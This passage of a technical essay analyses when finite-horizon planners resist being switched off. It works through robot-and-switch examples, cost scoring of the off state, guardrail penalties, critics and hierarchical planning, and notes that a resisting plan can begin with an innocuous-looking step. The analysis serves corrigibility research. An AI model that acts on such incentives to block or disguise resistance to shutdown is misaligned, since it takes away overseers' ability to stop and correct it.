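The planner complies if R(H) is the larger number. If the two are equal, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Dividing both sides by H gives an equivalent test, in which the planner resists if its best surviving plan costs less per step, on average, than being off. Unlike the long-run average, this average covers only H steps, so the effort of resisting affects it.

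A surviving plan needn't keep the planner on for all H steps. Suppose a machine costs nothing to run for three steps and 10 per step after that, while being off costs 1 per step. Over ten steps, complying with shutdown costs 10 and running throughout costs 70, but running for three steps and then switching off costs only 7. The machine therefore resists shutdown at the start and switches itself off after three steps.

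The threshold horizon is the shortest horizon at which resisting is strictly cheaper than complying.

### A robot five steps from its goal

A robot starts five steps from its goal, and each step adds a cost equal to its distance from the goal at the end of that step. If someone switches the robot off, it stays at distance 5 and incurs a cost of 5 per step. If it blocks the switch first, it spends one step without moving and then walks to the goal. Its total cost is then 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, with no further cost after it arrives.

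In a second version, the switch is two steps behind the robot, further from the goal, and the robot can block it just by reaching it. The person presses the switch at once if the robot stays put or moves toward the goal, but lets it walk back to the switch. The robot's distances from the goal are then 6, 7, 6, 5, 4 and so on.

| Horizon H | Comply | Block on the spot | Walk back to block |
|---|---|---|---|
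| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 31 |
| 7 | 35 | 15 | 33 |
| 8 | 40 | 15 | 34 |

The threshold horizon is 2 if the robot can block the switch on the spot and 7 if it has to walk to the switch and back. The walk takes four steps and adds 4 to the total compared with standing still. The next three steps save 1, 2 and 3, so the robot doesn't make up the 4 until step 7.

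A planner that scores only the final distance ignores the extra cost of the detour. It resists as soon as the robot can finish closer than 5, which lowers the threshold in the second version from 7 to 5. The gap between the two kinds of planner widens as the switch gets further away:

| Steps back to the switch | Threshold, summed cost | Threshold, final distance only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
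| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 43 | 21 |

For a planner that minimizes the final distance, the threshold is always one step more than the walk to the switch and back. For a planner that minimizes summed cost, the threshold grows faster, roughly with the square of the distance once the switch is far away, because a longer detour takes more steps and adds more cost at each one. Moving a switch out of a robot's reach therefore protects the switch better against a planner that sums cost.

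*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows the same effect with goals instead of a switch. An agent on a grid has three steps. It can get a reward of 50 at one corner or 20 at another, and it loses 1 for each move. If it is given the number of steps remaining, it learns to stay where it is whenever it can't reach either corner in time.

Advance notice also raises the threshold. Suppose the robot can block the switch on the spot, but the shutdown takes effect only at step 3. By then the robot could have walked to distance 3, where being off costs 3 per step. Over four steps, complying costs 13, the same as the best plan that blocks the switch. Over five steps, complying costs 16 and blocking costs 14, so the threshold rises from 2 to 5. The lowest-cost way to resist is to walk one step towards the goal first and block the switch at the last moment, so the robot's first action would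 look normal to an observer.

### How the off state is scored

The robot resists shutdown because its cost function assigns the same cost to being off as to standing still. Other ways of scoring the off state lead to different choices, even with the same task and switch.

If the cost stops at shutdown, c(off) is zero. When no cost is negative, R(H) can't be less than zero, so the planner never strictly prefers to resist, whatever its horizon. It may also seek shutdown when nobody has asked for it. Walking to the goal undisturbed has a total cost of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, whereas switching off at once has a cost of zero. Even if the robot has to take one step away from the goal to reach its switch, its total cost is 6, which is lower than the cost of walking to the goal at any horizon of two steps or more.

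When shutdown has a one-time cost, a longer horizon can make the planner more willing to comply. Suppose shutdown costs 12 once and nothing afterwards, and the robot can block the switch immediately. It resists at H = 1 and H = 2, is indifferent at H = 3 and complies from H = 4, because the cost of running keeps growing while the cost of shutdown stays at 12. If shutdown costs more than 15, the robot resists at every horizon.

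Adding the same constant to the cost of every state, including Off, raises both totals by H times that constant, so the choice stays the same. Adding it only to the live states can change the choice. Suppose being off costs 5 per step wherever the robot stands, and running costs an extra 3 per step for electricity. Over seven steps, blocking the switch on the spot now costs 36 and complying costs 35. Over eight steps, blocking costs 39 and complying costs 40. The shortest horizon at which the robot resists has therefore risen from 2 steps to 8. With an extra 4 per step it would be 16, and with an extra 5 the robot would never resist.

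The running cost also makes work less attractive, however. With the extra 3, an undisturbed robot that can switch itself off does so at any horizon up to four steps, and at five it is indifferent. It works when left alone and also complies with shutdown only at H = 6 and H = 7. In general, if U(H) is the lowest total for an undisturbed robot, designers who want both kinds of behaviour need

U(H) < H · c(off) ≤ R(H)

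with ties resolved in favour of complying. From H = 6 onwards, U(H) and R(H) differ by only 5 plus any running cost for the extra step needed before the robot reaches the goal. In this example that extra running cost appears in both totals at every step, so the gap stays at 5. A designer who adjusts only c(off) or the running cost has to hit this gap exactly, and it moves when the horizon or the task changes.

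### What zero means for an agent

The special role of zero extends beyond finite horizons. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied it in AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing a very broad class of hypotheses about its environment. Under some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that an agent maximizing expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward, even though nobody wrote that zero into its objective.

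Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The paper excludes situations in which every action has a value of zero. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus changes death from the worst outcome to the best. The proofs depend on the signs of the rewards, not on a particular discount rate, so the same reasoning covers a planner that counts rewards only over the next H steps.

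*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a harder example, in which death is a risk rather than a certainty. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The other gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. With a discount that halves the weight of each step, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risk. If the designer also gives death a reward of −3, the safe policy is best again. Martin and colleagues likewise note that the reversal disappears if someone sets the reward for death explicitly and shifts it along with the others.

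Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has to mean death. It may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped producing predictions, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they point out that interpreting it as death requires a designer to assign utilities to histories that end early. Planners face a similar problem in practice when a simulator stops partway through a candidate plan. A program that adds up only the costs it has received gives every missing step a cost of zero, whether the machine was off or the simulator had failed.

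Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent designed to seek its own termination would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving further. They call the idea tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Another drawback is that such an agent can switch off before doing any work, as the robot with a free off state does when its switch is within easy reach.

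AIXI can't observe its own death, so every step it survives makes a safe environment look more likely. Its estimate of the probability of death provably tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, even if the true probability doesn't. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. The proof depends on AIXI's starting beliefs, but a planner that learns its model only from data gathered while it was running also lacks examples of its own shutdown. Engineers can correct this by including records from machines that people switched off.

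### The same error in working software

In imitation learning, a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains an agent to maximize it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that several popular methods gave the state after the end of an episode a reward of zero, often implicitly. Some of these methods could learn only positive rewards, which encouraged agents to prolong the episode, while others could learn only negative rewards, which encouraged agents to end it early.

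The smallest example in Kostrikov and colleagues' paper has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return to the first state once before finishing. With the paper's rewards and γ = 0.99, this detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77, even though the expert never took the detour. Kostrikov and colleagues propose adding a variable that marks the end state and learning that state's reward from the data, as for any other state.

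*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. It argues that the remedy can fail when an episode can end in several ways. If most of the expected reward comes from being in the end state, the agent may treat any quick ending as equivalent to the expert's. A planner with a single off state has the same problem, because a cost on that state alone can't distinguish a shutdown a person requested from one the machine caused by damaging itself.

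*DERAIL* (2020) includes two tasks that test for the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the sign alone determines whether ending early is best. The documentation for imitation, a software library for this kind of training, warns that an algorithm can solve some common benchmarks by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". By default, the library blocks several reward-learning methods from training on tasks whose length can vary.

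This is better evidence about how the off state is scored than about deliberate resistance, because ending an episode in these tasks involves no person or switch. It does show that competent programmers can set c(off) to zero without noticing, and that the sign of the remaining costs then strongly affects behaviour.

A planner can avoid shutdown even if its designers want it to seek shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives some reward for each action that brings it closer to being off, because those actions help it reach that goal. It may then stay on to keep collecting the reward. Suppose being off costs 0 and standing beside the switch costs −1 per time step. Standing there for ten time steps totals −10, so the planner approaches the switch and never presses it.

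### Why the swap fails for costs

Krakovna and Kramar swap the rewards of the off state, which they count once, and a state that the agent can revisit. This works only if several visits are worth more than one visit, which is false when rewards are negative.

Suppose the off state has a reward of −3, the revisited state has a reward of −1, and the agent can make the equivalent of ten visits. Shutting down is worth −3 and staying on is worth −10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth −1 and staying on is worth −30. Shutting down is better in both cases, so the swap doesn't produce an objective that favours staying on.

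Adding more states to visit doesn't necessarily repair the argument. Suppose the agent can settle in any one of nine such states for ten visits, and the costs of the nine states and of shutdown are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying on then has a lower total cost with a probability of about 35%, far below the 90% that the theorem guarantees for nine states with non-negative rewards.

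The exchange argument fails because the rewards are negative and the off state's reward is counted only once. If the off state's −3 also applied ten times, shutdown would be worth −30 and staying on −10 before the swap, and shutdown −10 and staying on −30 after it. The argument would then work for costs as well as rewards. So before applying the theorem to a cost minimizer, one has to check whether its costs stop accumulating at shutdown.

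### Charging for resistance

A guardrail cost, as LeCun proposes, enters on the left-hand side of the condition. If G(H) is the total guardrail cost of the cheapest resisting plan, chosen with that cost included, the planner resists when

R(H) + G(H) < H · c(off)

where R(H) now stands for that plan's other costs. Unlike a cost on all live states, the guardrail leaves U(H) unchanged, so it widens the range in which the robot works when left alone and complies when asked.

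From H = 5 onwards, blocking immediately saves the robot 5H − 15. A one-time penalty of 10 raises its threshold for blocking from a horizon of 2 to 6, a penalty of 100 raises it to 24, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 204. No fixed one-time penalty is enough for every horizon, because the saving grows with H. A penalty of 5 at every step after blocking is enough, because a robot with a blocked switch then never does better than one that is off.

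Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large a repeated penalty must be for a discounted agent. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives −C at every step. Let H* be the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the unsafe state. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the agent always chooses safe actions when

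C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and H* = 10, C must exceed about 0.11 at γ = 0.99 and 1,023 at γ = 0.5. The proof covers deterministic environments and requires a safe action to exist. To apply it to shutdown, designers would have to classify running with a blocked shutdown switch as unsafe.

For a penalty that falls only once, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that some finite size is always enough if the time to failure has an upper limit and the agent discounts the future. Larger penalties are then also safe and don't worsen the agent's choice among safe plans. But the required size grows exponentially with the time to failure, measured against how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Massiani and colleagues note that it can be extremely large for short-sighted agents. For example, if a penalty falls twenty steps after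 the choice, it must be about 8 times as large as the saving it has to offset at γ = 0.9, and about a million times as large at γ = 0.5. (Both figures measure the saving at the moment of choice.)

A hard cut-off removes even this guarantee, because increasing a penalty that falls after step H has no effect. Designers can avoid the problem by penalizing the act of blocking shutdown instead of the later harm.

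A longer horizon helps a planner avoid collisions but can also make it resist shutdown. In simulated control tasks, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, with a horizon of ten steps, had fewer safety violations than several other methods. If the robot that walks back to its switch also needed ten steps of foresight to avoid collisions, its horizon would be above its threshold of 7 for resisting shutdown. Shortening the horizon to 6 would make it comply, but it would then foresee some collisions too late to avoid them.

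### When shutdown is uncertain

People don't always press the switch, so a planner may have to weigh the loss from resisting now against a small risk of shutdown at every later step. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyzes this case for an agent that discounts future rewards and has one fixed reward stream. The agent earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it is off. People switch it off with probability p at each step unless it takes control. Taking control always succeeds, but the agent gives up one step's reward and loses a further C.

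If the agent never takes control, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it does so at once, its total is γ/(1 − γ) − C. Taking control is therefore better when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 1% and γ = 0.99, the agent resists if C is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With p = 10% and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.7. With p = 50% and γ = 0.5, the limit is negative, so the agent complies even if C is zero. When C is zero and p is 1%, the agent resists only if γ exceeds about 0.91.

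A finite horizon gives a similar pattern. Suppose p is still 1%, but a horizon of H steps replaces the discount, and the agent earns its first reward immediately unless it takes control. Resisting shutdown then becomes worthwhile at H = 15 if C is zero and at H = 52 if C is 10. So even a slight risk of shutdown can justify resistance, but only if the horizon is long enough for the risk to accumulate.

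These results depend on giving being off a reward of zero. If each step of running gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 1% expects a total of about −50 if it leaves the switch alone and −99 if it takes control without penalty. It therefore doesn't resist shutdown, and a higher p would improve its expected total.

Saklakov also claims that an agent without a built-in aversion to taking control almost always has a positive incentive to do so. This relies on a misreading of Turner and colleagues, who proved that a majority of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown under certain conditions. They did not prove that the exceptions have probability zero. The claim also conflicts with Saklakov's own formulas, in which agents comply if they are short-sighted or face a high C.

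The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a more general version of the comparison, a theorem that Thorstad describes. In it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, reasons backwards from later choices and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. The agent then prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. A guardrail on blocking can change the result because it violates the assumption about tampering.

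Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. A person who asks a machine to stop may know of a danger, so the request should make the machine expect worse consequences from carrying on. For a planner with a fixed cost function, this raises the predicted cost of plans in which it stays on. Over six steps, the robot that can block its switch on the spot lowers its total cost by 15 if it does so. If its cost function assigns 100 to a collision, and a request to stop makes its model predict a collision with a probability above 15% if it carries on, complying has the lower predicted cost. The request has this effect only if the model connects it with something that the cost function already counts. If the person wants the robot off for a reason that has no cost attached, such as needing the room, the request doesn't change the predicted cost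 of either plan.

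## Whether a planner's horizon stays short

The threshold horizons for the robot and its switch assume that nothing after step H counts, but few planners in practical use ignore later steps entirely. Engineers add terminal costs, replan after every action and use coarse planners to direct fine ones. Any of these can make a planner with a small H act as if its horizon were much longer.

### Why engineers add a terminal cost

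The main reason is stability. Engineers want a proof that a controller which replans for ever will settle at its target instead of drifting away from it. Suppose the model is accurate, neither the costs nor the terminal cost V are ever negative, and from any state s where a plan can end, some action leads to a state s′ with

c(s′) + V(s′) ≤ V(s)

In other words, V(s) is at least as large as the total cost of some way of continuing from s. After taking the first action of its best plan, the planner can keep the rest of that plan and add the action from the condition at the end. This new plan's total is lower than the old one by at least c(s₁), the cost just incurred, so the best total falls by at least that much at every replanning. Because the total can't fall below zero, the costs incurred must shrink towards zero, and if only the target has zero cost, the system ends up there.

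The off state's only successor is itself, so the proof's condition there becomes c(off) + V(off) ≤ V(off), which is true only if being off has zero cost. In that case, the proof also covers a machine that settles by switching itself off.

If being off has a positive cost, the condition fails in the off state. Engineers who can't meet the condition everywhere often require every plan to end inside a region where it does hold. This rule, added for stability, excludes the off state, so the planner has to reject every plan that ends in shutdown, however high the cost of the alternatives. If its model includes the switch, the planner therefore resists shutdown whenever it can find a plan that the rule permits.

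### One planned step and a critic

Suppose the robot that starts five steps from its goal has a 20-step task but plans only one step ahead. Without a terminal cost, it is indifferent between complying with shutdown and blocking the switch on the spot, because both cost 5 at the first step.

Suppose the planner also has a critic like the one in LeCun's design, which acts as a terminal cost. If the critic is accurate, it predicts a remaining cost of 19 × 5 = 95 after shutdown and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 after blocking. Complying then costs 100 in total and blocking costs 15, so the robot blocks the switch at once. If the switch is two steps behind the robot, the first step back costs 6 and the critic predicts another 28. The total of 34 is still far below 100, so the robot sets off for the switch even though its one-step plan is too short to reach it.

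One planned step plus a critic that covers the next six is equivalent to a horizon of 7, the threshold for walking back, so the critic doesn't need to cover all 19 remaining steps.

The robot's choice therefore depends on the critic's estimate for the off state. If the critic's estimates for the other states are correct, the robot blocks a switch within reach when the off-state estimate is above 10, and walks back to a more distant switch when it is above 29.

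| What the critic has learned | Estimate after shutdown | Switch within reach | Switch two steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true cost of staying off | 95 | Blocks it | Walks back to it |
| Standing robots are usually jammed | 40 | Blocks it | Walks back to it |
| Standing robots soon walk on | 10 | Indifferent | Complies |
| Nothing counts after shutdown | 0 | Complies | Complies |

The third row is quite a plausible result of training only on running robots, because the critic will probably treat a robot that is off like one that is standing still, as with the switched-off truck. The compliance depends on this mistake by the critic. Adding records of switched-off machines would correct it, but if those records assign a cost of 5 per step to being off, the correction creates an incentive to resist being switched off. Engineers who collect such records should decide what cost to assign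 to being off before they train on them.

### A learned value in practice

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a cost of this kind in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*. They used a joint-embedding world model, the type LeCun proposes, which converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. Planners that use such a model usually minimize the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image. Destrade and colleagues trained the embeddings so that this distance approximates the discounted number of steps from one state to the other.

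They point out that such a value lets a planner account for what happens beyond its explicit horizon. They also found that the learned values were inaccurate, and expect the worst errors for states that are far apart, because the training data contain few such pairs. They recommend training on states that span the whole environment. An off state that never occurs in the data is an extreme case of the shortage they describe.

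Shutdown also creates a problem for planners that represent remaining cost as a distance to the goal. With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that is off has a remaining cost of 100, while one that is five steps from its goal has a remaining cost of about 4.9. The distance from the off state to the goal should therefore be very large. But an ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so the distance from the goal to the off state would also be very large, even though a single press of the switch leads there. A quasi-distance avoids this problem because it can differ by direction. In Destrade and colleagues' tests, planners with a learned quasi-distance did best, with a success rate of 63% in a maze compared with 54% for a standard model. A quasi-distance therefore improves ordinary planning and also makes it easier to represent the cost of shutdown.

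Their training method may still underestimate the risk of shutdown. It gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected, and they acknowledge that the method is biased in random environments. If people switch a machine off at unpredictable times, its environment is random.

### When a means becomes an end

A critic's estimate should be added to the total once, at the end of the plan. If designers add it at every step, they repeatedly reward the planner for being close to success. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy analyze this error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

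Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states. A waiting state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and a goal gives a large reward M. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state the agent can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose someone treats the intermediate state as valuable in itself and gives it a reward of 5. Under this faulty reward, staying there earns 5 per step and always moving on earns about 1.03, so the agent stays forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. They prove that mixing reward with value to any fixed degree leads to this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

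The error can arise when a program learns a reward from human choices. People comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method attributes their preference to what happened during the clip. If each clip shows a single transition, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In an earlier study, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going on to the key.

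Marklund and colleagues describe a machine that stays on to collect reward for approaching shutdown. Their case applies this idea informally, without an experiment.

Their theorem uses the long-run average, but a rolling horizon of two steps is enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose being off is worth 100 once, and standing beside the switch is worth 5 per step. A planner with H = 1 presses the switch. With H = 2, pressing at once is worth 100, while standing for one step and then pressing is worth 105, so the planner stands. At the next step it plans afresh and gets the same answer, so it never shuts down, even though every plan it makes includes shutdown. If the task had a fixed deadline, it would press the switch at the last step.

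### What a chain of short plans can reach

Replanning can bring a machine to a place where a shorter horizon is enough to make resisting worthwhile, even though no single plan gets longer. For the robot with a switch two steps behind it, the threshold horizon is 7. One step nearer the switch, the threshold would be 4, and right beside the switch it would be 2.

Suppose the robot plans four steps ahead and there is a charging point next to the switch. At its starting position, complying costs 20 and going back to block the switch costs 24, so it complies. But if its battery runs low before anyone tries to switch it off, it goes to the charging point, seven steps from its goal. If someone then tries to switch it off, complying costs 28 and blocking the switch first costs 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22, so the robot resists. It never planned to approach the switch in order to block it, and a test at the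 starting position would not have revealed the problem.

A chain of short plans can also end up where one very long plan would. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey, describes the turnpike property, which means that optimal plans over long horizons spend most of their time near a steady state. The name comes from long car journeys, where the fastest route usually joins a main road early and leaves it late. A plan may leave the steady state near its end because costs beyond the horizon don't count. A planner that carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning never reaches that final part, and control theorists have used the turnpike property to prove that such planners converge. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) presents replanning over a short horizon as a way to approximate optimal behaviour over a very long or infinite one. If the steady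 state is "at the goal with the switch blocked", a moderate horizon may be enough for the machine to behave as if its horizon were infinite.

The turnpike property doesn't hold for every horizon or every system. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) proves it for horizons that are "large enough" and notes that deciding whether a horizon is large enough remains a practical problem. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) studies systems in which the steady state can depend on the starting point. A machine with an off switch has a similar dependence, because if it starts off, it can't reach any steady state in which it is running.

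### Coarse plans that direct fine ones

Robots have to act on very different timescales. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) contrasts joint torques, which change every few milliseconds, with actions such as inserting a battery, which take seconds or minutes. LeCun's design handles this by planning at several levels. In a typical hierarchical planner, each level has its own model. The top level predicts the state after its first long step, and that state becomes the target for the level below.

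Suppose the robot's high-level planner looks two steps ahead, its low-level planner looks four steps ahead, and each high-level step spans four ordinary steps. The low-level planner alone would comply with shutdown, as in the example with the charging point. But the high-level planner looks eight ordinary steps ahead, and over that horizon complying costs 40 while walking back to block the switch costs 34, so it chooses to resist. Its first subgoal is to be five steps from the goal with the switch blocked. The low-level planner then minimizes its distance from that subgoal, so it goes to the switch. An engineer could not predict this from the low-level planner's horizon and cost formula alone.

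The subgoal has this effect only if it includes the state of the switch. If the high-level model describes only the robot's position, standing still meets the subgoal perfectly.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of what high-level models keep. It trained up to four levels together, each with its own embeddings. In one simulated environment, a coloured dot moved smoothly but jumped to a random place every 35 steps on average. Higher levels lost the dot's position but kept the agent's. They discarded little in manipulation tasks, where everything changed at similar speeds. Like the dot's jumps, a person's decision to press an off switch is hard to predict far in advance, but the off state is easy to predict once it has begun. A high-level model might therefore lose the warning signs of shutdown but still represent the off state that follows.

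In a simulated maze for a four-legged robot, the hierarchy with three levels succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 18% for a single-level planner. At the start of each run, the bottom level planned 10 simulator steps ahead and the top level planned 100.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) shows why developers want this on real robots. To pick up a cup and put it somewhere else, an arm may first have to move away from the final position. A single-level planner with a horizon of six steps never succeeded, because its cost made it take the direct route. A two-level planner with the same low-level model succeeded in 70% of trials. When the researchers gave the single-level planner a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal, it succeeded in 80%. It could already carry out the movements but couldn't choose the detour itself, and walking back to a switch is the same kind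 of detour.

### How far current planners look ahead

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a joint-embedding model that Meta used to control robot arms in two laboratories. Its planner minimizes the distance between the last predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image, carries out one action and plans again. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) and the two hierarchical systems use costs of the same form.

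| Planner | Planning horizon | Time covered | Learned value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2*, real arms | 1 step | 0.25 seconds at the training frame rate | No |
| Maes and colleagues' model, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 23 steps | 20 to 115 simulator steps | No |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, real arm | 2 low-level and 2 high-level steps | Up to about 4 seconds | No |
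| Zhang and colleagues, recorded robot video | 36 low-level and 12 high-level steps | 7.2 seconds | No |

The last row is for plans that the researchers compared with recordings of human operators, without running them on a robot.

The arms in the first row reached goals many steps away with a horizon of only one step. The distance to the goal image acts as a crude, hand-written terminal cost, so reducing it at each step is often enough. It wasn't enough for moving a cup, so people in effect did the long-range planning by supplying two intermediate images, and the planner succeeded in 80% of trials.

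Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, say that engineers have written the cost by hand in every such model deployed so far. They consider a separate learned value model risky because the planner can't detect its errors. Their planner uses the prediction model itself to estimate how likely the goal is given a sequence of actions. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image, compared with 60 when the cost was a hand-written distance.

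This cost is informative only as far ahead as the model learned to predict. For more distant goals, it ranks the correct actions no better than chance. But Hu and colleagues can extend its range without changing the planner, by training the model on longer predictions. A review of the planning code would not reveal that the system could now plan for more distant goals.

The cost is also close to the objective of Russell's coffee robot, which is only to maximize the probability of success. In a test where actions had uncertain results, the planner reached its goal in 86% of cases with this cost and 38% with the distance. If such a model learned about shutdown from its data, and shutdown fell within its range, the planner would favour actions that made shutdown less likely.

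The V-JEPA 2 planner's model has no explicit way to represent shutdown. Its inputs are camera images, the position and orientation of the gripper and how far it is open, and the commands sent to the arm. It learned from about 62 hours of video of human-controlled arms. An arm without power would look like an arm at rest, so the model would probably keep predicting that commands would move it. The model therefore gives the planner no incentive to resist shutdown, however long the horizon.

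The planner could still interfere with a person by accident. Its cost compares whole images, and a hand reaching for the switch makes the scene look less like the goal image. If the model predicted that some movement would make the hand withdraw, that movement might get a lower cost. This is speculation, but it wouldn't require the planner to have a concept of being switched off.

The tasks in the table measure whether a machine reaches its goal, and none of them involves an off switch. The closest experimental evidence comes from the grid world of Farquhar and colleagues, where agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. Researchers could test shutdown avoidance directly by adding an off state to one of the simulated mazes and including shutdowns in the training data. They could then lengthen the horizon, or improve the critic, until the planner takes a detour to avoid being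 switched off.
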